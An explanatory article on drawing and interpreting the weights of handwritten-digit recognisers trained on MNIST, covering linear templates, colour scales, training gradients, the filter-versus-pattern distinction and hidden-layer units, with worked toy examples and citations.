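# Visualising neural network weights: what the pictures reveal about handwriting recognisers

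## How the weights of a digit recogniser are turned into pictures

Weight visualisation means drawing a neural network's weights as pictures. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them on many examples. In a simple network that takes images as input, each weight in the first layer belongs to one pixel. Anyone with a copy of the network can make a weight image by placing each of these weights at its pixel's position and colouring it by sign and size. Researchers have drawn weight images since the 1980s to try to see what a network responds to.

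A handwriting recogniser is a trained network that takes an image of a handwritten character and outputs a score for each possible character. Most of the examples use MNIST, a public set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The task is easy by present standards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, gives an accuracy of about 90% for a classifier that links the pixels directly to the ten scores, and 95 to 98% for a network with a few hundred units in between. Convolutional networks, which apply small grids of weights across the whole image, exceed 99%.

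### The running example

A good example is the network in *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, then two layers of 16 units, then 10 output units, one per digit (written 784-16-16-10). The two middle layers are called "hidden" because their values are neither input nor output. They have 16 units each only because that many fit on the screen.

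Each unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies every value that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number of its own, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

A bright pixel raises the weighted sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias sets how large the weighted sum has to be before the unit becomes active. The unit then applies a non-linear function to z to get its activation. 3Blue1Brown's network uses the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Newer networks mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a non-linear function, each output would be just a weighted sum of the pixels, and the hidden units would add nothing.

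The network has 13,002 adjustable numbers. The first hidden layer has 784 × 16 = 12,544 weights and 16 biases, the second has 16 × 16 = 256 weights and 16 biases, and the output layer has 16 × 10 = 160 weights and 10 biases. About 96% of these numbers are first-layer weights, so sixteen pictures, one for each neuron in that layer, can show nearly all of them. The pictures leave out the other 458 numbers, which determine how the network turns the first layer's weighted sums into an answer.

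In 3Blue1Brown's version the ten outputs are separate sigmoid values, and the largest one is the answer. Many recognisers use softmax instead, which turns the ten final sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

If there were only three classes, with sums of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between the sums matter, so sums of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

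Training starts from random weights, as 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains. The error for each training image is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and the right answer (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the rest). The cost is the average error over all training images. Its gradient is a list of 13,002 numbers, one for each weight and bias, which give the direction of steepest increase. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases by a small step in the opposite direction, with a length set by the learning rate. It ends at a low point of the cost, which depends on the random start. The finished network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, according to 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*.

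Speckle in the corners of a weight image is often left over from the random values the weights had before training. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) derived the gradient for a single weight as a product of two factors, one of which is the value at the weight's input. For a first-layer weight, that value is the pixel. The corner pixels of MNIST are black, or 0, in every image, so the gradient for the weights attached to them is always 0. These weights keep their initial values unless training also shrinks all weights a little at each step.

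### From a column of numbers to an image

The first-layer weights are stored as a table with 784 rows and 16 columns. To draw one hidden unit, a program cuts its column into 28 runs of 28 numbers and stacks them from top to bottom in the order the pixels were read, so that each weight lies where its pixel does. This doesn't change the arithmetic; ml4a's online tutorial *Looking inside neural nets* points out that the grid and the usual diagram of lines and circles express the same equation. 3Blue1Brown colours positive weights blue and negative ones red, using brightness to show magnitude.

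A toy version with nine pixels shows the whole thing. Suppose that a unit has the weights −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1. Cut into threes, they form this grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

In colour, this is a blue bar between two red ones, which suggests a detector for a horizontal stroke across the middle. The negative rows stop a large bright blob from exciting the unit as much as a thin stroke, which it would do if those weights were zero. The next table gives the weighted sum for five inputs, with bright pixels at 1 and dark ones at 0, and the ReLU output for three biases.

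| Input | Weighted sum | Output, bias −3 | Output, bias +3 | Output, bias −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke across the middle | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Stroke across the top | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke down the middle | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All nine pixels bright | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With a bias of −3, the natural reading of the weight image is right. With a bias of +3, the unit is active on a blank image and on almost every other image. With a bias of −7, it is never active, because the weighted sum cannot exceed 6 when pixels are between 0 and 1. The weight image is the same in all three cases because it does not include the bias.

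The picture also leaves out the unit's outgoing weights. If the connection from this unit to the output for 7 has a weight of +2, a middle stroke raises the score for 7. At −2 it lowers the score, and at 0 it has no effect on it. The picture doesn't show the non-linear function either, so a viewer cannot tell whether doubling a stroke's brightness doubles its effect or barely increases it. The network has another layer between the sixteen units pictured and the answer.

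The second hidden layer is much harder to draw. Each of its units has 16 incoming weights, which connect it to other units rather than to positions in the image, so any grid of them would be arbitrary. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, give this as the reason why pictures of first-layer weights are common and pictures of deeper ones are rare. To read the deeper weights, one first needs some idea of what the units at both ends respond to, much as someone reverse-engineering a compiled program has to work out what each stored value represents.

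### The choice of scale

Giving each picture its own colour scale hides the size of the weights. Suppose a second toy unit has weights a thousandth of the first one's, −0.001 and 0.002. If the lowest weight in each picture is black and the highest is white, the two pictures are identical, even though the second unit's weighted sum can never exceed 0.006. Noise left over from the random initial weights can look like a bold pattern for the same reason.

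A scale that runs from the lowest weight to the highest also has no fixed shade for zero. In the toy grid, zero would be dark grey, a third of the way from black to white, so a weight with no effect would look mildly negative. ml4a colours its weights this way, with the lowest black and the highest white. 3Blue1Brown's pictures avoid the problem by using two colours that meet at zero.

Using one scale for all the units in a layer fixes the first fault. The example code in *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, from the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, does this by setting the limits of the scale to half the minimum and half the maximum weight in the whole first layer. This makes mid-sized weights easier to see, but every weight beyond those limits appears solid black or white. Even a common scale does not show which unit matters most, since a large outgoing weight can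 make up for small incoming ones.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A weight image is easy to confuse with a picture of activations or gradients. The weights are fixed once training is over, while activations and gradients depend on the input image.

The toy unit with bias −3 has an activation of 3 for the middle stroke and 0 for the all-bright square. Its gradient with respect to the pixels measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. On the middle stroke the unit is active, so the gradient is exactly the grid of weights. On the all-bright square the sum is well below zero, so a small change in the pixels doesn't affect the output, and a picture of the gradient would be blank. For a whole ReLU recogniser, the gradient of one digit's score is a mixture of the first-layer weight images, in proportions that depend on the input.

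Pictures of that second kind concern a single case. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, opens its chapter on visualisation by remarking that a convolutional network's millions of weights have no obvious individual meanings, then turns to saliency maps, which mark the parts of a given image that a prediction comes from. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) prints such a map for a single handwritten 7, with red for pixels that favour the answer "7" and blue for pixels that count against it. 3Blue1Brown uses these colours the other way round, and a reader who saw the map without its caption could well mistake it for a weight image.

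### Where the pictures come from

Drawings of weights are older than MNIST. In *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski studied networks whose units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the weights. In one test, two groups of four units had to communicate through only two hidden units. The researchers drew each unit as a small map of the entire network, with white rectangles for positive weights, black ones for negative weights, and larger rectangles for stronger weights. This is now called a Hinton diagram. It also showed each unit's bias, in the position where the unit would connect to itself. One unit in each group had a positive bias, which they explained by noting that its code left both hidden units off. Most weight images today leave out the bias. In *Separating Figure from Ground with a Boltzmann Machine*, Sejnowski and Hinton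 used a related drawing, with black and white units in place of connecting lines, for a network that worked on images.

Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network on the relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and drew the weights from the inputs for the 24 people to six hidden units. They interpreted one unit as separating the English from the Italians, another as encoding a person's generation, and a third as encoding the branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four relationships left out of training, which fits this interpretation but does not test it for each unit. To make the weights easier to interpret, they shrank all of them by 0.2% after every weight change, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large. The legibility of a weight image therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

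LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a convolutional network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and tested it on another 2,007. Its first layer had twelve kernels, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights that the network applied at 64 positions across a 16 by 16 image. The network misclassified 5.0% of the test digits, compared with 8.1% for a network with 40 hidden units that did not reuse weights in this way. LeCun and colleagues looked at the twelve learned kernels and judged that some of them resembled known feature detectors, such as ones that respond to a change in brightness or to a dark centre with a bright surround.

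*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a second paper from the same group (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues), shows an input digit, a kernel and the resulting map of activations side by side. This is still about the clearest way to show that weights and activations are different things. In that paper white stands for −1 and black for +1, the reverse of Hinton's convention, so readers of old weight images have to check the caption each time.

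Most newcomers now probably meet these pictures through scikit-learn's example. Its script trains a network with 40 hidden units for eight passes over part of MNIST and displays the weight images for 16 of the units. The network classifies 95.3% of the test images correctly. The developers suggest that weights that look unstructured may mean the network did not use some of them, and that very large weights may mean the learning rate was too high or the regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small) too weak. The example does not test either suggestion. Both are sensible reasons to investigate further, but the first is easy to over-apply. The hidden units of 3Blue1Brown's network have weight images that look almost random, yet that network is right 96% of the time.

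Interpreting a weight image raises three questions. Is it faithful, meaning that the impression it gives matches what the network computes once the bias, the non-linear function and the outgoing weights are applied? Is it unique, or could another network with the same behaviour have a quite different picture? Is it evidence about behaviour, for example that the recogniser will read a 7 with a crossbar correctly, or only about the values of the weights?

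## Networks without hidden layers: what a digit template means

Weight images are most faithful when a network has no hidden layer at all. Each of the 784 pixels then connects directly to each of the ten outputs, which makes 784 × 10 = 7,840 weights and ten biases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, builds a classifier for 28 by 28 images in this way. The weights that feed one output form one weight image, called a template because the output stands for a whole digit. The score for digit k is

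zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ

Here wₖ is the template, x is the input image, and the dot stands for the weighted sum of the pixels. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

Anyone who has the ten templates, an exact colour scale and the ten biases can rebuild the recogniser and work out its answer to any image, including images unlike anything in MNIST, because there are no other steps between the image and the answer. A pixel of brightness 0.5 with a weight of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the score, whatever the rest of the image looks like. In a network with hidden layers, the same pixel may add a lot, a little or nothing, depending on which units are active.

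### Why the 0 template has a dark centre

The ten templates that ml4a drew for such a network look like blurred digits, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows a similar set. In ml4a's picture, the template for 0 has a dark centre. ml4a explains that the network is trained to give 0s a high score and everything else a low one. Large weights on pixels that are usually inked in a 0 raise the score for 0s. Low weights on pixels that are blank in a 0 but inked in other digits lower the score for those digits, and the clearest example is the hole in the middle of the 0.

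On ml4a's scale black is the lowest weight, so the dark centre marks negative weights rather than weights near zero, and ink there lowers the score for 0 instead of having no effect. A 0 with a slash through it therefore gets a lower score for 0 than the same digit left open. This follows from the template alone, but whether the network's answer changes also depends on the other nine templates.

ml4a also sorted the mistakes of a different recogniser, which had a hidden layer and an accuracy of about 90%, by how confident it was. Digits with big loops tended to come out as 0 and digits with thin lines as 1, which is roughly what one would expect from the templates of the simpler network too.

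### How training produces the templates

Training never shows the network a template, so the blurred digits have to come out of the gradient. Softmax recognisers usually minimise the cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the correct digit is c, the softmax formula gives

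−log p = −z_c + log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

A small increase in the score zₖ changes the second term at the rate pₖ, the probability of digit k. It changes the first term at the rate −1 if k is the correct digit, and otherwise not at all. The two together make pₖ − yₖ, where the label yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. A small increase in one weight of template k changes zₖ in proportion to the pixel under that weight. The gradient for the whole template is therefore the image itself, multiplied by pₖ − yₖ. Over all training images it is

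gradient for wₖ = sum over n of (pₙₖ − yₙₖ) xₙ

where xₙ is the whole of image n. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient, set by the learning rate η. After any number of steps the template is

wₖ = starting wₖ + sum over n of cₙₖ xₙ

and the coefficient cₙₖ is η times the total of yₙₖ − pₙₖ over all the steps.

A template is thus its starting value plus a weighted sum of training images. Images of digit k have positive coefficients, because 1 − p is positive, and images of all other digits have negative ones. For MNIST, training therefore adds roughly 6,000 images to each template and subtracts roughly 54,000. The coefficients vary widely, because an image that the network already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing more, while one that it keeps misclassifying contributes at every step. *Deep Learning for Physicists* proves the same weighted-sum property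 for linear models with a squared error and a starting value of zero, and uses it to replace the parameters with one number per training example.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy recogniser with two classes, nine pixels and no biases. It has one training image per class. The 0 is a ring, with every pixel except the centre at 1, and the 1 is a vertical bar, with the three pixels of the middle column at 1. Both templates start at zero, and the learning rate η is 1. At the start, each class has a probability of 0.5 on both images, so the first step adds half the ring to the 0 template and subtracts half the bar. The recogniser then gives the ring a probability of 0.998 of being a 0, but gives the bar a probability of only 0.73 of being a 1. The second step therefore adds almost no more of the ring to the 0 template but subtracts another 0.27 of the bar.

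| Pixels | Ink in the 0 | Ink in the 1 | 0 template after step 1 | 0 template after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners and middle of the left and right edges | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle of the top and bottom edges | Yes | Yes | 0 | −0.27 |
| Centre | No | Yes | −0.50 | −0.77 |

The centre turns dark at the first step, as in ml4a's picture. More surprisingly, the weight at the middle of the top edge ends up negative, so ink there counts against 0 even though the 0 has ink there. Both training images have ink at that pixel, so it carries no information about the class, and its weight only acts as a substitute for the missing bias. A reader who took the template for a picture of a typical 0 would wrongly conclude that a 0 has no ink there.

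With real data, training settles when the gradient reaches zero. At that point, for every pixel, the total ink in the images of digit k equals the total ink in all the images when each image is weighted by its predicted probability of being k. The class averages therefore constrain the predictions, and the templates take whatever values make the predictions meet that constraint.

### Pixels that never had ink

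The weighted sum of training images is 0 wherever no image has ink, so the speckle in the corners is left over from the starting weights and has nothing to do with handwriting. *Dive into Deep Learning* starts the weights as Gaussian noise (random numbers, most of them close to zero). A network without hidden layers trains just as well from zeros, and the corners would then be flat.

The random weights can still affect the scores if, for example, a scanner leaves a bright mark in a corner. The weights under the mark then add to some scores and subtract from others. Pixels with ink in only a few training images are a milder case, because only those images determine how far the weights move from their starting values.

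The same rule applies to the first layer of networks with hidden layers. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) describes a 784-128-128-10 recogniser from which a program removed the smallest weights. In the first layer, the weights for pixels in the corners had the smallest average size. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, point out the same effect in game-playing networks, where the weights for board squares that were never active keep their small initial values. A small weight can therefore mean either that a pixel was not useful or that the training data gave no information about whether it was, and the weight image looks the same in both cases.

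All this assumes that a blank pixel has the value 0, and many programs shift the pixel values before training. *Abstract Learning via Demodulation in a Deep Neural Network* (2015), for example, normalises MNIST to zero mean. There are several ways to do this, and they have different effects on the corners:

- If the program subtracts one overall average from every pixel, a blank pixel becomes about −0.13 on a scale where full ink was 1. The gradient for a never-inked pixel is then −0.13 times the gradient for the bias. All such pixels move together by the same amount, so the speckle survives on top of a uniform tint, and the tint acts as a second bias.
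- If the program subtracts each image's own average, the value of a blank pixel varies from image to image. The never-inked pixels still move together, but they no longer follow the bias exactly.
- If the program subtracts each pixel's own average over the training set, a never-inked pixel stays at 0 and its weights don't move.

An evenly light or dark border in a template may come from the preprocessing. A reader who doesn't know how the programmer prepared the images could easily mistake it for a learned rule about margins.

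### Adding the same picture to every template

Even in this simplest network, the templates are not unique. Adding any image v, such as a photograph of a face, to all ten templates changes every score by the same amount, v · x. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so all ten probabilities stay exactly the same for every input, even though every template now contains a face. *Deep Learning for Physicists* uses this property of softmax to keep the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer. If the outputs are ten separate sigmoids, adding v changes their values but not which one is largest.

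Only the differences between templates carry meaning. For two digits, say 4 and 9, the softmax formula gives

log(p₄ / p₉) = (w₄ − w₉) · x + b₄ − b₉

To see why the recogniser prefers one digit to another, we can draw the difference between their templates. Adding the same image to all ten templates changes neither this picture nor the predictions, and adding the same number to all ten biases doesn't change the predictions either. The network's 7,850 parameters therefore include 785 degrees of freedom that have no effect on the predictions (one for each pixel and one for the biases), leaving 7,065 that do.

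The sign of a single weight therefore does not reliably show whether ink at that pixel makes the digit more probable. Suppose that at one pixel the 0 template has a weight of +2 and the other nine templates have +3. Ink there raises the score for 0, but it lowers the probability of 0 because it raises the other nine scores more. An easy remedy is to subtract the average of the ten templates from each one. A positive weight then means that ink raises the score for that digit by more than it raises the average score.

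Training adds nothing to the part that all ten templates share. For each image, the ten values of pₖ − yₖ add up to 0, because the probabilities and the labels each add up to 1. The ten gradients therefore cancel, and the sum of the templates stays at its starting value. If the templates start at zero, they always add up to zero at every pixel. If they start at small random numbers, their sum is the noise from those numbers, which a penalty on large weights shrinks. The shared part is therefore probably small in most tutorial pictures. Someone who has only a file of weights can't be sure of this, but can quickly check by computing the average template.

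### Filters and patterns

Differences between templates show exactly how the recogniser uses each pixel. They don't necessarily show whether a pixel helps to tell one digit from another in the data, which is often what readers want to know. Neuroscientists ran into this problem with linear classifiers of brain recordings, because they commonly took a large weight as a sign that the measured place was involved in the mental activity under study. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this inference can fail even when the classifier is the best one possible. They warned that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut in the wrong place. They call the weights a filter, which describes how to extract a signal from the measurements, and distinguish it from a pattern, which describes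 how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement.

An example with two pixels shows how the two ideas differ. Pixel 1 contains a signal s, which is 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't, plus a disturbance d, such as uneven light in the scanner. Pixel 2 lies in the background and contains only d. In this example, the following four cases are equally common.

| Signal s | Disturbance d | Pixel 1 (s + d) | Pixel 2 (d) | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
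|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Pixel 1 alone doesn't reliably show whether the signal is present, because it is brighter in the third case, which lacks the signal, than in the second, which has it. Subtracting pixel 2 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), and a weight image would show two equally strong pixels of opposite colour. But pixel 2 takes the same values whether or not the signal is present. The pattern, which is how much each pixel changes on average when the signal goes from 0 to 1, is (1, 0).

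Haufe and Meinecke's paper also gives the formula that converts weights into patterns. For a single score y = w · x it is

a = Σ w / Var(y) = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, a table of how much each pair of pixels varies together, and Var(y) is the variance of the score. In the example, the two pixels have variances of 1.25 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and the score has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), and dividing by 0.25 gives (1, 0). For several scores, the formula is A = Σ W S⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, and S is the covariance matrix of the scores. The covariances come from data, so the weights alone are not enough to compute a pattern.

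Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use nearly the same two-input case and conclude that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. If pixel 2 picked up only half of the disturbance, the best weights would be (1, −2), so the uninformative pixel would have the larger weight even though the signal had not changed. Haufe and Meinecke's paper has a noisier example of this effect. The first of two measurements has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

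Their simulation comes closer to a weight image, with 64 measurements in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal is in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger disturbance is in the upper left and upper right. The researchers trained classifiers on 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary weights and 0.65 or 0.76 with two kinds of penalty on large weights (regularisation). After conversion with the formula, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. Regularisation makes a weight image tidier, and in this simulation it also brought the image closer to the true pattern. But in the example they show, all the classifiers, including the regularised ones, still put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal.

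These cases prove that a large weight need not mark an informative pixel, but they don't show how often this happens in handwriting. Weights and patterns have the same shape when the pixels are uncorrelated and vary equally. MNIST is far from that, because strokes are several pixels wide and neighbouring pixels tend to light up together. Kindermans and his co-authors tested VGG-16, a large network for recognising photographs, and found that the first layer's weights were fairly similar to the patterns. In the higher layers, the weights captured the signal little better than random directions did. The first-layer result gives some reason to trust pictures of first-layer weights, but it may not carry over to digit recognisers, because VGG-16 has small kernels and a digit template has 784 weights.

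Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the argument to other kinds of models. Statisticians call an input like pixel 2 a suppressor: it carries no information about the class by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing a disturbance from another input. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. If the inputs were independent, the same weights would instead mean that each input adds its own evidence. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a linear model unambiguously without knowing how the variables in its training data are related. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a two-input case and finds that several popular explanation methods also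 mark the suppressor as important. A saliency map has the same problem, because for a linear score it is the template.

The template is still an accurate description of the network, which uses exactly the weights (1, −1) and would give worse answers if pixel 2 were deleted. The mistake is to read the template as a description of digits.

A standard toolbox for brain researchers now includes the conversion from weights to patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because part of the raw weights' role is to cancel correlated noise. ml4a and scikit-learn instead draw the raw weights. For a digit recogniser, a simple approximation of the conversion uses the label in place of the score. The pattern for 7 is then proportional to the average 7 minus the average of all other digits. This picture shows where 7s differ from the rest, and making it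 requires no network.

### Templates compared with average digits

ml4a remarks that its templates look almost like averages of many images of each digit. If they were only that, there would be little point in training. A program could average the training images of each digit and compare every new image with the ten results. Goworek and colleagues measured an accuracy of 82.0% for this method. *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*, a personal web page from 2015, reports 8,236 correct answers out of 10,000 for a variant that scales the averages to the same length and takes the dot product with each. Without the scaling, digits with a lot of ink had an advantage and the accuracy was only about 60%.

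These methods use the same kind of formula as the trained network. The squared distance between an image x and an average digit m is x · x − 2 m · x + m · m. The first term is the same for all ten digits, so the nearest average is the one with the largest value of m · x − ½ m · m. This is the formula for a network without hidden layers, with the averages as templates and −½ m · m as the biases. Training keeps the formula but produces different templates and biases. *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports about 90% accuracy for a trained network of this kind, after a few seconds of training. Longer training raises the accuracy to about 92%.

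| Templates | Biases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average digits | None | About 60% |
| Average digits, scaled to equal length | None | 82.4% |
| Learned from the gradient | Learned | 90 to 92% |

Since every row uses the same formula, the gap comes entirely from the values of the templates and biases. Training removes about half of the mistakes that occur when average digits serve as templates. An average ignores how pixels vary together. A thick pen, for instance, brightens many pixels whatever the digit, and learned weights can partly cancel this, as the weight on pixel 2 cancelled the disturbance. Training also gives more influence to images the network classifies poorly, whereas an average counts every image equally. These departures from the average improve classification, but they also make the template a less reliable picture of the digit.

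One template per digit is still a severe limit. *Collaborative creativity* notes that its linear model copes badly with digits that are shifted, rotated or resized, because the weights don't move with the ink. The 2015 web page also reports 96.7% accuracy from comparing each test image with every training image and using the label of the closest one. Much of what a linear recogniser misses is therefore variety within a class, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, which a single template must blend.

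The blending goes much further with photographs. ml4a trained a network of the same kind on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and it reached 37% accuracy. The templates are vague blobs of colour. A cat can face either way, stretch out or curl up, so blending the pictures leaves no clear shape. The templates for aeroplanes and ships are mostly blue around the edges, because those pictures tend to have sky or water there. These templates describe their network as completely as the digit templates describe theirs. They show that blue around the edges raises the score for a ship, even when the picture is of a cat in front of a blue wall.

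## Networks with hidden layers: whether the units detect strokes and loops

A hidden layer breaks the direct link between a pixel and a digit's score, so its weight images are no longer templates. Many people hope to find parts of digits in them instead, a hope 3Blue1Brown describes for the 784-16-16-10 network. Each unit in the first hidden layer would respond to one short edge. Each unit in the second would stand for a component such as a loop near the top, and its activation would be close to 1 for any roughly loop-shaped pattern there. The output layer would then only need to learn which components make up each digit, such as a loop above a line for a 9.

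If the hidden units detect strokes and loops, the first-layer weight images should show short bars with the opposite sign on either side. Second-layer units should respond to loops and lines even when writers place them a little differently. The output weights should be positive for the parts a digit has and negative for those it lacks. A weight image can directly test only the first of these predictions.

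### What the first-layer images look like

3Blue1Brown's own network fails that test. The lesson describes the network's 16 weight images as "almost random", with loose patterns and strange blobs instead of edges. When it feeds the network an image of random noise, the network labels it "5" as confidently as it labels a real 5. 3Blue1Brown attributes this to the training, which used only centred digits and a cost function that never rewarded uncertain answers.

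The noise demonstration is weaker evidence about strokes than the weight images are. If each noise pixel is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, the pixel values add up to about 392, compared with about 100 for a typical MNIST digit. The noise also lights up the corners, where the weights still have their random starting values. The weighted sums in the first layer can therefore be far outside their range in training, so even a network of perfect stroke detectors might give a confident answer.

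A fully connected network has no built-in tendency to find strokes because, as 3Blue1Brown points out, training doesn't use the fact that some pixels are next to each other. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network would learn just as well, and its weight images would be shuffled too. Any stroke in a weight image must therefore come from the data, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be bright in the same images.

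ml4a drew a smaller network, with a single hidden layer of ten units, and its weight images are easier to describe. Some look like pseudo-digits and others like half loops, diagonal lines or holes. Because the hidden units connect directly to the outputs, ml4a could show each unit's outgoing weights below its picture. The output for 0 favours units with high weights around the rim, where a 0 has its ink, and the output for 1 favours units with high weights in the middle. (ml4a also writes that the output for 0 disfavours units with low weights in the middle. This is probably a slip, since those units suit the hole in a 0.) ml4a concludes that a hidden layer lets the network learn several kinds of 0 and several kinds of 1.

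The gradient explains why pseudo-digits appear. As with a template, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight image is a weighted sum of training images, so with plain gradient descent the finished picture is its random start plus such a sum. The difference lies in the coefficients. For a ReLU unit that feeds softmax outputs directly, one training step adds an image of digit c in proportion to

v_c − (p₀v₀ + p₁v₁ + … + p₉v₉)

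as long as the unit is active on that image. Here v₀ to v₉ are the unit's outgoing weights and p₀ to p₉ are the network's current probabilities. The step adds the image if the unit supports the correct digit more than it supports the network's current guesses, and otherwise subtracts it.

Suppose a unit has outgoing weights of +1 to the outputs for 4 and 9 and 0 to the rest. For an image of a 4, the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and 0.2 for 7. The coefficient is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the step adds some of this 4 to the weight image. If the network gives 7 and 9 probabilities of 0.5 each for an image of a 7, the coefficient is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the step subtracts some of this 7. The weight image becomes a blend of 4s and 9s minus 7s, which could well look like a pseudo-digit.

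Half loops can arise in the same way. An 8 is roughly a 3 with its left side closed, so a unit that separates 8s from 3s should have positive weights along the two missing arcs. The unit may encode only the difference between two whole digits, even though someone who sees half loops in its weight image might conclude that the network has broken the 8 into parts. A relevant exercise, suggested by 3Blue1Brown, is to draw a 3 in the online demo, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which first-layer units change as the answer changes.

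### Reading the output weights digit by digit

Checking the prediction about output weights requires a different picture. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained a 784-64-16-10 recogniser on MNIST for ten passes and drew a heat map of the weights between the 16 units in its last hidden layer and the ten outputs. They then described the strongest connections for five of the digits.

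| Digit | Hidden units that support it | Hidden units that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

They conclude that each digit depends on its own combination of supporting and opposing hidden units rather than on a single unit. This broadly fits the hope that the units detect strokes and loops, since such components would also combine in this way. The individual entries fit less well. Unit 6 supports both 0 and 1, which share hardly any strokes. Units 2 and 3 support 6 and oppose 9, as detectors for a loop at the bottom would, but unit 2 also supports 1, which has no loop.

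A positive weight from a hidden unit to an output doesn't always support that digit because, as with templates, softmax depends only on the differences between the unit's weights to the ten outputs. The unit's effect on a score also depends on its activation, which is multiplied by the weight, and a heat map of weights doesn't show how active each unit usually is.

To find out what a hidden unit responds to, Yerrapati and colleagues average all the training images that activate it and subtract the average of those that don't. In the terms used for linear classifiers, the resulting picture is closer to a pattern than to a filter. If a unit responded only to the flat base of a 2, its picture would still show nearly the whole digit, because the rest of the 2 usually appears with the base. These pictures help describe which images activate a unit, but they can't show which pixels it uses.

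### What makes the pictures tidier

A first-layer weight image has a noisy part, left over from the random starting weights, and a learned part made from training images. The learned part tends to be smooth because strokes are several pixels wide. Anything that shrinks the noise or strengthens the learned part makes the picture tidier, whether or not it changes how the network recognises digits.

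The clearest case is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. At the rate of 0.2% per step that Rumelhart and his co-authors used, a weight that receives no gradient falls to 13.5% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. On MNIST this removes the speckle in the corners. The speckle doesn't affect the answers because those pixels never have ink. Weight decay also shrinks the weights that do affect the answers, so it may change what the network learns.

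Longer training can also make the weights look smoother. According to scikit-learn, its 40-unit example stops training early to save time, and more training would make the weights much smoother. The usual advice is to treat noisy first-layer pictures as a possible sign of too little training or regularisation.

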